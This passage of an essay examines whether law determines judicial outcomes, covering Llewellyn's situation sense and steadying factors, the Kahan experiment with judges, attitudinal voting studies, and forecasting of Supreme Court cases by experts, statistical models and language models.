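The distinction also limits what Solum's example can prove. Vidal could not lawfully win, but a judge who disliked Vidal's novels might rule for Solum for that reason alone. An easy case refutes the claim that law never justifies a single outcome, but it doesn't show how often judges rule as they do because of the law.

### Do cases look easy because lawyers think alike?

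Singer accepted that many decisions are predictable but denied that doctrine makes them so. In a passage Solum quotes, Singer wrote that people can often predict a decision if they know enough about its context, including the community's customs and the decision-maker's ideology. Doctrine would then be useful for predicting results without causing them, like last year's rainfall in Yablon's comparison.

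Solum asked how the causes Singer mentioned could bypass doctrine. Judges often report that rules constrain them, and the simplest explanation is that they consult the rules and stay within them. If customs and ideology shape the rules, and judges then follow the rules, doctrine is still among the causes of their decisions. It is reasonable to ask for a mechanism, but judges' reports are weak evidence of constraint if, as Kennedy thought, judges avoid finding out what moves them.

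Clare Dalton, a critical scholar of contract law, saw another problem with Singer's answer. She thought the conflicts in doctrine come from conflicts in people's values generally. If so, shared values should be as unsettled as the rules, and it is hard to explain how anyone can use those values to predict decisions.

In *The Myth of the Rule of Law*, Hasnas, a libertarian legal scholar, made the same kind of argument as Singer. He thought that judges reach similar decisions because they have similar ideological backgrounds, and that people wrongly credit the rules for the resulting stability. FEE, a libertarian foundation, quotes him as saying that it is "because the law is basically stable that it appears to be determinate".

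All rules depend on shared understandings. A red light means "stop" only because people agree that it does. But such understandings can give a rule definite content. *Finding Law* observes that people routinely follow norms of etiquette, fashion and language that nobody enacted, and that these norms often have determinate content. Schauer notes that even an instruction as vague as "be honorable" can be quite definite in a community whose members agree about what honour requires. If agreement of this kind settles a case, the case is not open merely because the words alone did not settle it.

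Hasnas has a stronger point, which is that judges may agree because they share political views. One test is to imagine replacing them with judges who have the same language and legal training but very different politics. A socialist judge and a libertarian judge would both reject a twenty-year-old presidential candidate. They might well disagree about Singer's argument for socialism. If so, today's agreement against it may depend partly on who becomes a judge. Nobody can run this test on a whole legal system, so it is hard to know how many apparently easy cases would fail it. The everyday examples, such as red lights and witnessed wills, would probably pass.

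The strong thesis still has defenders. Pi, in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, argues that neither examples nor words can determine a rule, so neither precedents nor statutes can limit the legally correct outcomes of any dispute. On this view, any pattern in decisions must come from outside the law, perhaps from social conditioning, economic rationality or interest-group politics. But if social conditioning leads everyone to understand "thirty-five" the same way, a statute that sets thirty-five as the minimum age will exclude a candidate of twenty. The conditioning can be called an external cause, but the statute's wording still affects the outcome, because a statute that said "eighteen" would let the candidate in.

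### How much of the thesis survives

Strong indeterminacy fails, and Solum argued that critical scholars would be better off without it. They believed that legal doctrine helps keep some people in power over others. But if judges could reconcile any result with doctrine, doctrine could not be to blame for bad decisions, and reforming it would achieve nothing. Moyn avoids this problem by holding that law is often determinate enough to serve oppression routinely, while its vaguer parts leave room to contest that oppression.

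The weaker thesis has held up fairly well. Solum, who has since revised some of his 1987 views, concluded even then that doctrine underdetermines the results in "many, but not all, actual cases". Schauer called the realist claim about litigated cases "quite compelling". Hart always accepted that judges make law in cases that existing rules don't settle. Dworkin is the main dissenter, but even he did not claim that anyone could prove the right answer in a hard case to a competent opponent.

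None of these writers measured how much of the law is open, and Solum warned that any figure would depend on what one counts as a case. A survey of lawsuits would omit Vidal's claim against him, which is so hopeless that nobody would bring it. A survey that included every lawful purchase and every stop at a red light would make open cases look extremely rare. There is a good chance that the law is open when two parties have each spent heavily to bring a point of law before an appeal court, even though it is well settled on everyday questions such as whether to stop at a red light.

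## Can the craft of judging make appeals predictable when the rules do not?

The law is most likely to be unsettled in appeals, and by the 1950s many American lawyers thought judges decided them however they pleased. Llewellyn wrote *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) to restore their confidence. He still believed that a competent lawyer could build a sound legal case for either side of any appeal worth bringing, but he argued that a lawyer who understands how appeal judges work can usually predict which side will win.

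Llewellyn called this predictability "reckonability", by which he meant reasonable regularity rather than certainty. Julius Cohen, in *Llewellyn's Lea-Ways* (1962), compares it to a merchant's sense of which goods the public will buy. Henry Slesser, a former English appeal judge, reports in *The "Reckonability" of Appeals* (Slesser, Ilsley and Kelly, 1963) Llewellyn's estimate that about eight appeals in ten had a foregone result. Cardozo had estimated nine in ten.

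Covell (2000), in *Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors*, considers Llewellyn's book *The Common Law Tradition* a substantial retreat from the radical realism of the 1930s. Rohan (1963), in an article with the same title as the book, thinks Llewellyn's position hardly changed during his life. Llewellyn presented the book as a product of realism, which he regarded as a method of looking freshly at what courts do, not a philosophy. Rohan is probably closer to the truth, because Llewellyn had been writing since the 1930s that rules often guide judges.

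### The fourteen steadying factors

Llewellyn identified fourteen features of American appeal courts that make their decisions more regular. In plain words, Covell's list runs as follows:

1. judges with training and experience as lawyers;
2. legal doctrine;
3. known techniques for working with doctrine;
4. a felt responsibility to reach a just result;
5. the working assumption that each case has one right answer;
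6. a published opinion giving the court's grounds;
7. a fixed record of the facts from the court below;
8. issues that lawyers have narrowed and worded in advance;
9. argument by opposing lawyers;
10. decision by a group;
11. judges' honesty, and their security against attack by people who dislike their decisions;
12. a bench whose members lawyers know;
13. the general style of judging in the period;
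14. the professional office of judge.

Llewellyn considered the office of judge the most important factor. It puts constant pressure on judges to be honest and impartial and to handle precedents faithfully. It also requires effort, because a judge has to look for a fair result with "All-of-Us" in mind, not only the litigants. Llewellyn usually named something that offsets each factor, and for this one he named the enormous differences between judges' personalities. Slesser adds that the book never discusses the very different ways American lawyers become judges. This is a serious gap, because a judge who must soon win an election feels pressures that a judge with a secure appointment does not.

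The fixed record matters because an appeal court normally hears no new facts, so most of the factual disputes that worried Frank have already been settled, rightly or wrongly. Llewellyn admitted that appeal judges still sometimes sense facts that the record leaves out and react to them.

Hutcheson had waited alone for his hunches, but an appeal court decides as a group. Llewellyn thought that groups take a broader view than individuals and go to extremes less often, though he conceded that some courts had been completely dominated by a single judge.

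Judges and lawyers have learned the same ways of following, limiting and extending precedents. This makes decisions steadier and lets a lawyer work out what a court might do with an awkward case. But these same sixty-four techniques also give courts so much leeway that knowing them helps a lawyer list the possible results more than predict which one the court will choose.

More surprisingly, Llewellyn conceded that under the conditions of his day, argument by opposing lawyers was more likely to make results less predictable, largely because the lawyers on the two sides were so often unequal in skill. In principle, such argument brings out the important issues and puts the relevant authorities before the court.

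Rohan describes the assumption that each case has one right answer as a fiction, but one that Llewellyn counted as a steadying factor. Judges who believe a right answer exists will presumably keep looking for reasons their colleagues could accept, whether or not Dworkin was correct that there is one.

Together, these factors make it plausible that an appeal court behaves more regularly than a committee of seven strangers would. But most of the factors don't help a lawyer predict which side will win. A fixed record, for example, limits what the judges can disagree about without favouring either party. To predict the winner, Llewellyn relied mainly on what he called situation sense.

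### The type of case and the people in it

Suppose a widow sues a railway. A judge may pity her, but her widowhood has no bearing on what railways should owe to the people they injure. Llewellyn called such facts the "fireside" equities of a case. He wanted judges to look past them to the type of situation the case represents and work out what rule would suit it. Situation sense is the trained ability to do this.

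In the bicycle case, the guest is a student who cannot afford another bicycle, which is a fireside fact. The type of situation is travellers leaving belongings in an inn's yard overnight without telling anyone. A judge with situation sense would want to know whether inns usually lock their yards, whether guests expect someone to keep watch, and whether inns or guests can more easily insure against theft.

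Llewellyn took the theory behind this from Levin Goldschmidt, a German legal historian and commercial lawyer. Goldschmidt wrote that every pattern of facts in ordinary life contains "its appropriate, natural rules, its right law". He thought the right rule depends on human nature and on the conditions of a particular time and place, so it is not eternal. The lawmaker's highest task, in his view, is to find this "immanent law" and put it into effect.

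One of Llewellyn's examples was a 1921 New York decision, *Legniti v. Mechanics & Metals National Bank*. The parties had made an oral contract for a £20,000 cable transfer. A statute required such contracts to be in writing, which was a strong objection to enforcing this one. But the judges learned from the briefs that dealers in foreign money commonly made these deals orally and that upsetting the practice would cause much inconvenience. The court upheld the contract. Llewellyn thought this wise, although he admitted that the judges had disregarded the plain text of the statute and that none of them had understood the trade until the lawyers explained it.

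He also thought that arguments about the type of situation persuade judges more reliably than appeals to pity. He compared pity to an undertow, which a judge feels and braces against, and the sense of a situation to a smooth ocean current. Judges go along with arguments about the situation without resentment because these concern what the rule should be, which is a proper subject for legal argument.

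### The Grand Style and the Formal Style

How much a court uses situation sense depends partly on the style of its period. Llewellyn believed that American courts worked in what he called the Grand Style from about 1800 to the 1870s. These courts welcomed precedents but tested them before relying on them. They considered the reputation of the judge who wrote the opinion, whether the rule fitted a broad principle that made sense, and what would happen if courts kept applying it.

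The Formal Style replaced the Grand Style in the later nineteenth century. It held that rules decide cases and that any change of policy is for the legislature. Judges wrote opinions as deductions, with an air of what Llewellyn called "single-line inevitability". He dated the style's decline, at least in some places, from 1905, and thought courts had since been returning to the Grand Style without quite realizing it. Lawyers who had learned to expect deduction mistook the change for arbitrary judging.

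Llewellyn argued that the Grand Style is more predictable than the Formal Style. When a rule produces a result that feels unjust, a Formal Style judge may work around it and conceal this in the opinion, so the next lawyer cannot predict when it will happen again. A Grand Style judge revises the rule openly and explains why. Over time, this should produce rules that make sense on their face, which even mediocre judges can apply consistently.

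This argument about concealment is persuasive, but Llewellyn's history is harder to accept because it assigns whole generations of judges to one style. One reviewer whom Rohan quotes doubted that judges in any period had been so alike. Cooperrider (1961), reviewing the book in *Llewellyn*, adds that early American judges had to work out principles because they had no comprehensive body of local case law. Judges in 1960 had a great deal of it, and many lawyers expected legislators, not judges, to make any major change.

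### How to predict an appeal

Llewellyn thought an average lawyer could learn to predict appeals in a short time. The lawyer should read the court's last two volumes of reports from beginning to end, paying less attention to what the judges held than to what was bothering them and what was helping them. The lawyer should then compare the rule that seems to govern the new case with the sense of the situation. Becht summarizes the rules of thumb that follow:

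- If the rule and the sense agree, the court will very probably apply the rule, and the sense also indicates how the rule will develop.
- If they conflict, the result depends on other things. A well-made rule is more likely to hold than a badly made one.
- If a rule states both a good reason and clear limits, decisions under it will be regular and just. Llewellyn called this the "Law of the Singing Reason" and admitted that such rules are rare.

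Suppose the court in the bicycle case thinks inns are much better placed than guests to prevent theft. The broad rule from the trunk case and the sense of the situation then both favour the guest, and her lawyer can be fairly confident. But if the judges think cyclists should look after their own bicycles, the two conflict. Her lawyer then has to guess whether the judges will follow the trunk case or confine it to its facts, and the rule of thumb helps little with that.

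Sometimes the sense of the situation supports more than one outcome. Llewellyn advised working out how the particular court would see it, and warned that if the choice was hard for the court, the prediction would remain "a chancy one". So his method works best on appeals that a good lawyer could probably have predicted anyway. It may still help with some of the others, but that needs evidence.

### Opinions from fifteen states

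Llewellyn gathered his evidence by reading published opinions. He began with cases from New York in 1842 and Ohio in 1844, to show that the Grand Style was an old tradition. He picked the pages at random, except that he made sure to include Judge Cowen of New York, whom he admired. The Ohio sample had only ten cases. He then read more recent opinions from New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio, taking the cases as they came.

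His largest study covered fifteen states, three from each of five regions. In each state he took a current series of decisions and read until he had found four that "overtly used situation-sense in the testing or shaping of the rule applied". The number of cases he had to read to find four indicated how common the practice was. If he found them before he had seen a reasonable range of the court's judges, he kept reading.

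He described the results from eleven states as "striking and conclusive". Washington's court used situation sense to an unusual degree. Indiana, Missouri and Kansas gave weaker support, though he found nothing there that contradicted his thesis. Only Alabama's supreme court was inconsistent with it, because he found little or no open use of situation sense in its opinions.

Julius Cohen granted that the samples were probably not untypical, and after reading them he shared many of Llewellyn's impressions. The samples are decent evidence that judges in most of these states openly discussed whether a rule made sense. But a search that continues until it finds four examples will succeed in any court that does this even occasionally, so the examples show how common the practice was only if we know how long each search took. Llewellyn also decided for himself which opinions qualified, and nobody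 else classified the same opinions independently, so we can't tell whether another reader would have found four in Alabama or fewer in Washington.

The samples also cannot show that situation sense decided the cases. An opinion that discusses the needs of bankers shows only that the judge thought those needs were a good reason to give in a published opinion. Rohan found it somewhat paradoxical that Llewellyn relied so heavily on opinions when he did not expect them to report how courts decide.

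The evidence that appeals can be predicted is weaker still, because Llewellyn already knew who had won. Cohen pointed out that a result can look obviously sensible once a court has reached and explained it. He asked how many lawyers would have seen the good sense of *Palsgraf*, a famous New York accident case, before the court decided it. He suggested giving lawyers the facts of undecided appeals, recording their forecasts and comparing them with the results. Llewellyn ran no such test, though others have since held forecasting contests.

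Becht defended the method by arguing that statistics would not work here. Cases differ in so many ways that a researcher would need either a vast number of categories or a few crude ones that hid the important differences. This is a reasonable objection to counting uses of situation sense, but it doesn't apply to Cohen's test, which only requires someone to write down who will win.

Such a test would have to separate easy appeals from hard ones. If Llewellyn was right that eighty appeals in a hundred have a foregone result, a lawyer who recognized those eighty and tossed a coin for the other twenty would get about ninety right. That score would not be evidence that the lawyer had situation sense in the hard cases, where it matters.

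### Whose sense?

In *The Creative Role of the Judge* (Clark and Trubek, 1961), Charles Clark, a federal appeal judge, and David Trubek made the sharpest attack on situation sense. They insisted, in a passage Rohan quotes, that "there are no immanent laws, easily grasped". A judge in a hard case has to choose between values, and they feared that a judge who believes the answer lies in the situation will feel less responsible for the choice. Henry Friendly, another federal judge, complained that what one judge regards as sense another often considers nonsense.

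Llewellyn's own examples support them. Cooperrider noticed that he often disagreed with a court about the sense of a situation even when the court had used the Grand Style. In one New York case, a trustee stole from two estates and used money from one to repay the other. The estate whose money he had used sued its bank, which had labelled the account "special" rather than "trustee". The court ruled for the bank. Llewellyn, who knew banking law well, thought banks were in a unique position to watch such accounts and could insure against the losses.

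If situations carried their own right law, it would be hard to explain why two careful observers find different laws in the same one. Cooperrider suggested that the sense an observer sees in a result may reflect the observer's own values or interests. If so, Llewellyn's advice to study the particular court is sound, because the lawyer needs to know what those judges value. This preserves much of the claim that appeals are predictable, but it brings Llewellyn close to the cynics he was trying to answer, who also thought that a lawyer should study the judge.

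Rohan also doubted that judges can separate the type of situation from the fireside facts. Some facts, such as a widow's grief, are easy to set aside, but many are harder to classify. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, a wooden wheel on a new car broke and injured the buyer. Buick had bought eighty thousand wheels from the same supplier, and none had proved defective before. Llewellyn classed this as a fireside fact in Buick's favour, but a carmaker's safety record surely has some bearing on what rule should apply to carmakers.

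Nearly all of Llewellyn's chosen illustrations came from commercial law, his own field, and critics suspected that he had picked examples that suited his argument. The objection does not apply to his state samples, which he took from running series of cases, but it raises the question of how far situation sense extends. Merchants and bankers have settled practices that a judge can learn and follow. When a child wants to sue a parent for careless driving, there may be no comparable practice, and a court has to weigh family harmony and the risk of fraud against the child's need for protection.

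Even where there is a practice to discover, judges mostly learn about it from lawyers who are paid to win. Llewellyn advised those lawyers to frame the issue so that accepting it decides the case, and to draft a passage that the judge can copy into the opinion. As Rohan observes, if both sides follow this advice, at least one of them will be trying to present a false sense of the situation as the real one. Llewellyn thought judges could protect themselves by picturing in practical detail how the business is supposed to work, because such details are hard to fake.

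Rohan's simplest objection was that state supreme courts regularly decided cases by four votes to three. He doubted that teaching all seven judges to look for the sense of the situation would make them agree much more often, and he thought few judges would expect it to.

### An experiment with judges

More than fifty years later, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested a version of Llewellyn's idea in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*. They treated situation sense as a trained habit of perception that draws judges' attention to the legally important features of a case and away from the rest. If judges have this habit, those with opposed political outlooks should agree about cases that divide the public.

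The researchers wrote two problems about how to interpret a statute, designed to trigger unconscious political bias. They gave the problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They also measured the participants' cultural values and asked for their views on contested issues such as climate change and legalizing marijuana.

One problem asked whether an officer had broken a statute by alerting a family-counselling centre, which was pro-choice in one version and anti-abortion in the other. The public's answers to the pro-choice version barely depended on their values. Kahan and colleagues report that 52 per cent of people with egalitarian and individualist values found a violation, as did 53 per cent of those who favoured hierarchy and community. In the anti-abortion version the two groups diverged, and 60 per cent of the egalitarian individualists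 found a violation. The other problem, about littering, divided the public more sharply.

The judges' and lawyers' answers did not follow their cultural values in either problem. The students divided along the same lines as the public, only modestly less sharply. Yet the judges were as polarized as the public about climate change and marijuana. They evidently reasoned about politics much as other people do, but they set their political views aside when they read these statutes.

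This evidence is better than Llewellyn's in an important respect because the researchers compared people with different values on the same problem, so nobody had to judge from an opinion whether its author had been sensible. The centre's view of abortion is also a good modern example of a fireside fact, and trained judges seem to have ignored it.

The experiment used only two problems, both about statutes, and the researchers recruited some of the judges through online seminars. The participants faced no real litigants, and no advocates tried to mislead them. The difference between students and lawyers may come from experience, as the researchers believe, but it may also arise because people who keep their politics out of legal work are more likely to stay in the profession.

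It is also unclear how open the two problems were. If a careful reading of each statute favoured one answer, the experiment shows that judges can follow fairly clear law despite their politics, which counts against the idea that they simply vote for their own side. But Llewellyn's harder claim was about appeals in which good lawyers can make a sound case for either party. Judges with different values might disagree about such appeals even if they can ignore a counselling centre's politics.

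Kahan and colleagues conclude that if only trained lawyers can see why a decision is neutral, members of the public will keep reading their own divisions into it and suspect the judges of bias even when there was none.

### What agreement leaves out

Training that makes judges agree does not make their opinions accurate accounts of how they decided. If every judge in a state has absorbed the idea that inns should bear the risk of theft, their opinions may still present each guest's victory as a deduction from the words "other articles" and never mention that idea. Llewellyn described Formal Style opinions in much this way. The experiment can't show whether the judges' opinions would have been accurate, because it compared their answers, not the reasons they might have written for them.

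Judges with the same training can also make the same mistake. If all 253 judges had misread the littering statute in the same way, their agreement would have looked just like good judgment. Kahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a bias shared by all judges would also hardly appear in court records, because people who recognized it would not bring cases they were bound to lose.

Llewellyn's own history of the courts contains an example. According to Slesser, Llewellyn thought judges had earned the public's respect in almost every period except the years around Theodore Roosevelt's presidency. Judges then used injunctions so freely that people called it "government by injunction", and a movement sought to remove many of them from office. Those judges worked in the Formal Style and had learned the same doctrine in the same way. A union's lawyer in 1905 could probably have predicted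 an injunction with some confidence and still had good reason to think it wrong.

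## What do forecasts and voting records show?

The judges in Kahan's experiment kept their politics out of two questions about statutes. On the United States Supreme Court, however, justices' votes seem to follow their politics, and political scientists have based a theory of judging on those voting records.

### Predicting votes from politics

Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth's attitudinal model holds that Supreme Court justices decide cases mainly according to their own ideological preferences. A fair test cannot infer those preferences from the justices' votes, because the votes are what the model is meant to explain. Segal (2017), in *All Relationships Dissipate Except This*, recounts how he and Albert Cover instead scored each nominee from liberal to conservative using editorials in four leading newspapers, two left of centre and two leaning right. The editorials appeared between the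 nomination and the Senate's confirmation, so the scores did not depend on the nominee's later votes on the Court.

They calculated the correlation between the scores and the votes. A correlation is 0 when two measures have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. For eighteen justices in civil liberties cases from 1953 to 1988, it was 0.80. Psychologists typically find a correlation of about 0.3 between people's attitudes and their behaviour. The correlation between scores and votes fell to 0.69 when Segal and colleagues added earlier justices, but it was 0.94 across all kinds of cases for the eight justices who sat just before the 2016 term.

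Howard Gillman, a critic of the model, complained that Segal and Spaeth had relied on civil liberties cases because those suited the model best. When Segal and Spaeth recalculated the correlation for nearly all the Court's cases since 1953, it dropped only from 0.758 to 0.757. A criticism by Epstein and Mershon has held up better. In *Measuring Political Preferences* (1996), they found that the scores worked well for some periods of the Court and poorly for others, and advised scholars to use the scores only for justices' overall records in civil liberties cases.

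Justices' ideology scores can also correlate highly with their average votes but predict single votes poorly. Suppose nine justices' shares of conservative votes rose in even steps from 45 to 55 per cent, exactly in line with their scores. The correlation would be perfect, yet anyone who guessed each vote from the justice's ideology would be right only slightly more than half the time. The real shares run from roughly 30 to 70 per cent, so even a justice at one end of the range votes contrary to their usual ideological direction in about three cases out of ten.

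The scores probably mix politics with views about law, too. An editorial may call a nominee conservative because she reads statutes literally, which is a legal method, even if it often suits conservatives. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) describes the case of a man convicted of making false statements to a federal bank regulator. The statute mentioned only "false" statements, not misleading ones. A computer model trained on the justices' past behaviour predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas, two of the most conservative, would vote to uphold the conviction. Both voted to reverse, possibly because they cared more about the wording of the statute than about being tough on defendants.

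### Panels of three

The federal courts of appeals sit one level below the Supreme Court and usually decide in panels of three. *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec, 2026) used a language model to classify about 440,000 published opinions of these courts from 1892 to 2025. The model's labels for liberal and conservative results matched those of human coders about 80 per cent of the time.

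Only about 8 per cent of the published decisions by three-judge panels over that period drew a dissent, and dissents are much rarer in unpublished decisions. In the Supreme Court's term that began in October 2024, at least one justice dissented in 31 of the 54 cases that Stiglitz sorted by vote. The Supreme Court chooses its cases, and it reversed the lower court in 41 of 56 that term. The courts of appeals have to take most of the appeals that come to them, and they uphold the large majority of decisions.

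A judge who privately disagrees with a decision may still sign it, so rare dissent does not prove that the law settled the unanimous cases. Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner have argued that judges avoid dissenting partly because it takes work, annoys colleagues and seldom changes anything.

Party matters on these courts, but much less than one might expect from the Supreme Court's record. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec counted a vote as aligned if a Democratic president's appointee supported a liberal result or a Republican president's appointee supported a conservative one. When all three judges came from the same party, about 57 per cent of their votes were aligned, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. On mixed panels, the figure was about two points lower for the two judges who shared a party and five points lower for the third judge. Before 1960 there was essentially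 no party pattern.

The effect also varies by subject. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein and colleagues found clear differences between Democratic and Republican appointees in areas such as affirmative action and sex discrimination, but none in criminal appeals. Alma Cohen, whose estimates Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec reproduce, studied cases where one party was plainly weaker, such as an individual suing a company. In about 554,000 decisions, panels of three Democratic appointees favoured the weaker party about seven percentage points more often than panels of three Republican appointees.

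Courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so differences between the cases can't easily explain that gap. Apparently, at least seven cases in a hundred would have come out differently before the other kind of panel. The true number may be higher, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out, but most cases may still come out the same way before either kind.

### Do justices follow precedents they dislike?

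Spaeth and Segal tested the influence of precedent more directly in a 1999 book. They checked whether justices who had dissented from a landmark decision accepted it in later cases on the same issue. In the great majority of cases, the justices kept voting for the position they had taken in dissent. Segal adds that he and Spaeth found no evidence that justices had followed precedent more in the past.

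Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer suggested in 2002 that precedent might work by changing which facts matter. In 1972 the Supreme Court announced that a government needs an especially strong justification for restricting speech because of its content. Richards and Kritzer compared free speech votes before and after that year and found a change in the statistical relationship between the votes and facts such as whether a restriction targeted content. Conservative and liberal justices could still disagree, but the precedent seemed to have changed what they disagreed about.

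Jeffrey Lax and Kelly Rader replied in 2010 that the test had treated every vote as separate evidence. Nine justices vote on the same case, so one unusual case can shift nine votes at once and make a chance difference look like a real change. They instead compared the observed change with the changes that result from dividing the cases at random, and found little evidence that precedents affected the justices' votes.

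The reply considerably weakens Richards and Kritzer's evidence, but it doesn't show that precedent has no influence, since a modest effect would be hard to detect in so few cases. Both sides also studied a court that rarely hears disputes its precedents clearly settle.

### Forecasting contests

Julius Cohen had proposed testing Llewellyn's claims by asking lawyers to forecast appeals before the court decided them. Theodore Ruger and colleagues held a contest of this kind for the Supreme Court's 2002 term, which Stiglitz summarizes. They asked 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers to predict cases in their own fields. Against them they set a statistical model that used just six facts about each case:

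- which court it came from;
- its subject;
- what type of party was appealing;
- what type of party was on the other side;
- whether the decision below was liberal or conservative;
- whether the party appealing had made a constitutional claim.

Without access to the briefs or the precedents, the model predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the experts. The two were about equally accurate on individual justices' votes, at 67 to 68 per cent. Their scores on outcomes could still differ because, as Feldman (2026) points out, a forecaster can get most of the votes in a case right and still miss the outcome by misjudging the pivotal justices. Taking the majority view of the experts who forecast each case would have raised their score on outcomes to 66 per cent.

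In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a statistical model that correctly predicted 70 per cent of outcomes and 72 per cent of votes when tested on nearly two centuries of decisions. Blackman had also started FantasySCOTUS, a public prediction league, in 2009. Its best players got up to 85 per cent of cases right, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026).

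Researchers then turned to language models. In *Blind Judgement*, an early attempt, Hamilton (2023) trained nine models, each on one justice's opinions. On 96 real cases, their predictions were somewhat better than chance. Stiglitz trained a larger model on lower-court decisions, briefs and transcripts of oral argument, where justices question the lawyers. He tested it on the 2024 term, which he had kept out of its training, and reran the older methods on the same term.

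| Forecaster, 2024 term | Outcomes correct | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing that the Court will reverse | 73% | 65% |
| Ruger and colleagues' method, slightly simplified | 72% | 68% |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's method | 75% | 68% |
| FantasySCOTUS players, combined | 76% | 81% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 82% | 74% |

Someone who knew only that the Court usually reverses (the first row) would have matched or nearly matched both of the older methods on outcomes. Stiglitz's model got 46 of the 56 cases right, only five more than that rule, and he warns that a single term is a small sample. When he retrained the model without the transcripts, it got 71 per cent of outcomes right, slightly below the rule. Much of its advantage therefore came from the transcripts' record of how the justices reacted to the lawyers. A justice's hostile question can reveal her vote without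 showing whether law or politics produced it.

Stiglitz's results also complicate the attitudinal model. If ideology alone decided votes, the justices furthest from the centre should be the easiest to predict. His model correctly predicted 86 per cent of the votes of the two most liberal justices, Sotomayor and Jackson, but only 67 per cent of Alito's and 70 per cent of Thomas's. It was right on eight of the nine cases that split the Court six to three, often along ideological lines.

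A language model can apparently predict outcomes well without special training. Stiglitz cites a 2026 paper by Amit Haim and colleagues in which several general-purpose models, given only prompts, correctly predicted between 76 and 82 per cent of the 2023 term's outcomes. But Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, warn that such a model may have been trained on a published case, including its result.

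*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the term that began that October. Much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from following the Court's usual ideological line-up rather than from analyzing the law in each case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. At least in those cases, a forecaster who paid more attention to the law might have done better.

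### Which disputes reach a judge

All these figures come from disputes that someone chose to litigate. Llewellyn and Schauer both warned that such disputes are unusual, and in 1984 the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed an explanation of how this selection works.

Suppose the guest's bicycle is worth $1,000 and a trial would cost each side $200. If the guest thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a trial is worth $700 − $200 = $500 to her, so she will accept any offer above that. If the inn puts her chance at 60 per cent, it expects a trial to cost $600 + $200 = $800 and will pay anything less to avoid one. They can settle at, say, $650. But if she puts her chance at 90 per cent and the inn puts it at 40, she will want at least $700 and the inn will offer at most $600, so they go to court. In general, a trial happens when

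(p − q) × J > C,

where p and q are the guest's and the inn's estimates of her chance of winning, J is the amount at stake, and C is what the two sides would save by settling.

When the law and facts are clear, the two sides usually make similar estimates of the outcome and settle. Judges therefore hear a disproportionate number of uncertain disputes. If the law plainly settled 95 of every 100 disputes and the parties resolved all of those privately, the law reports would contain only cases that the law did not plainly settle.

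Priest and Klein predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half the cases that go to trial. A win rate near 50 per cent is weak evidence for this, because it could also come from equal numbers of certain winners and certain losers. Stiglitz therefore looked at the probabilities of reversal his model gave before each decision. Most were somewhat above 50 per cent, and few were close to certain. He takes this as support for the theory, adjusted for the justices' tendency to choose cases they want to reverse. But a forecaster who knew only the overall reversal rate would give every case the same middling probability, so the clustering may partly reflect the model's limited ability to predict individual cases.

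The theory fits ordinary lawsuits less well. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts to forecast outcomes. Each time someone filed a document, the model estimated whether the case would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. It was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always guessing settlement. When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90 per cent chance, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, but it made such forecasts for only about one document in twenty.

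The most predictable cases were among the least likely to settle, contrary to what Priest and Klein's argument implies. Lera and colleagues suggest that many of these cases are never really contested, because a defendant who is sure to lose doesn't respond or a judge throws out a hopeless claim. Selection therefore distorts the record differently at different levels, because trial courts still process many clear cases while the Supreme Court hears few.

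The best predictor in this study was how similar earlier cases had ended. Knowing the judge and the law firms added little. This could mean that judges follow doctrine, since courts are supposed to treat like cases alike. But similar cases may also end alike because large companies keep suing individuals who have no lawyer, and the earlier results may already reflect any influence of judges.

A case can be unpredictable even when the law is clear. As Frank insisted, a forecaster who cannot tell which witness the judge will believe cannot predict the decision from even the clearest rule. Lera and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their data to distinguish gaps in the law from evidence missing from the court file.

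### Why prediction does not establish cause

An outcome can be predictable from doctrine, from politics, or from both. The table lists four hypothetical disputes before a panel of judges known to sympathize with employees.

| | The judges' politics predict the outcome | The judges' politics do not predict the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctrine predicts the outcome** | An employee sues for wages that a statute plainly entitles her to. | Two companies dispute a bill, and their contract plainly fixes the price. |
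| **Doctrine does not predict the outcome** | An employee sues under a vague statute, and the precedents conflict. | Two companies dispute a vague clause in their contract. |

In the wage case, a forecaster who read only the statute and one who knew only the judges' politics would both correctly predict that the employee would win. The judges' opinion will cite the statute, but the voting record would be the same whether that opinion describes exactly what moved them or is pure rationalization.

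If the employee wins under the vague statute, the political forecast has done better, and we can reasonably suspect that politics made the difference. But the judges may have honestly found her legal arguments more convincing, with their politics influencing that judgment. Nor does an unpredictable result show that the judges' stated reasons weren't their real ones. Nobody could predict the outcome of the dispute over the vague contract, yet the judges may have read the briefs with open minds and decided for the reasons they gave.

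Some predictors in the forecasting contests explain very little. Always guessing "reverse" picks most of the winners but doesn't explain why any of them won. Yablon's comparison with rainfall made the same point about doctrine.

Cases in which doctrine and the judges' politics favor different outcomes are more informative. If the same panel rejects an employee's claim because she filed it a day late, sympathy for employees cannot explain the decision. But such cases are scarce in the records, since few people pay to bring a claim that is plainly too late. Researchers would also have to decide what doctrine required in each case, which is often what the parties were arguing about. And because the facts of every case differ, as Posner and Saran note, an unmeasured factor may explain the result.

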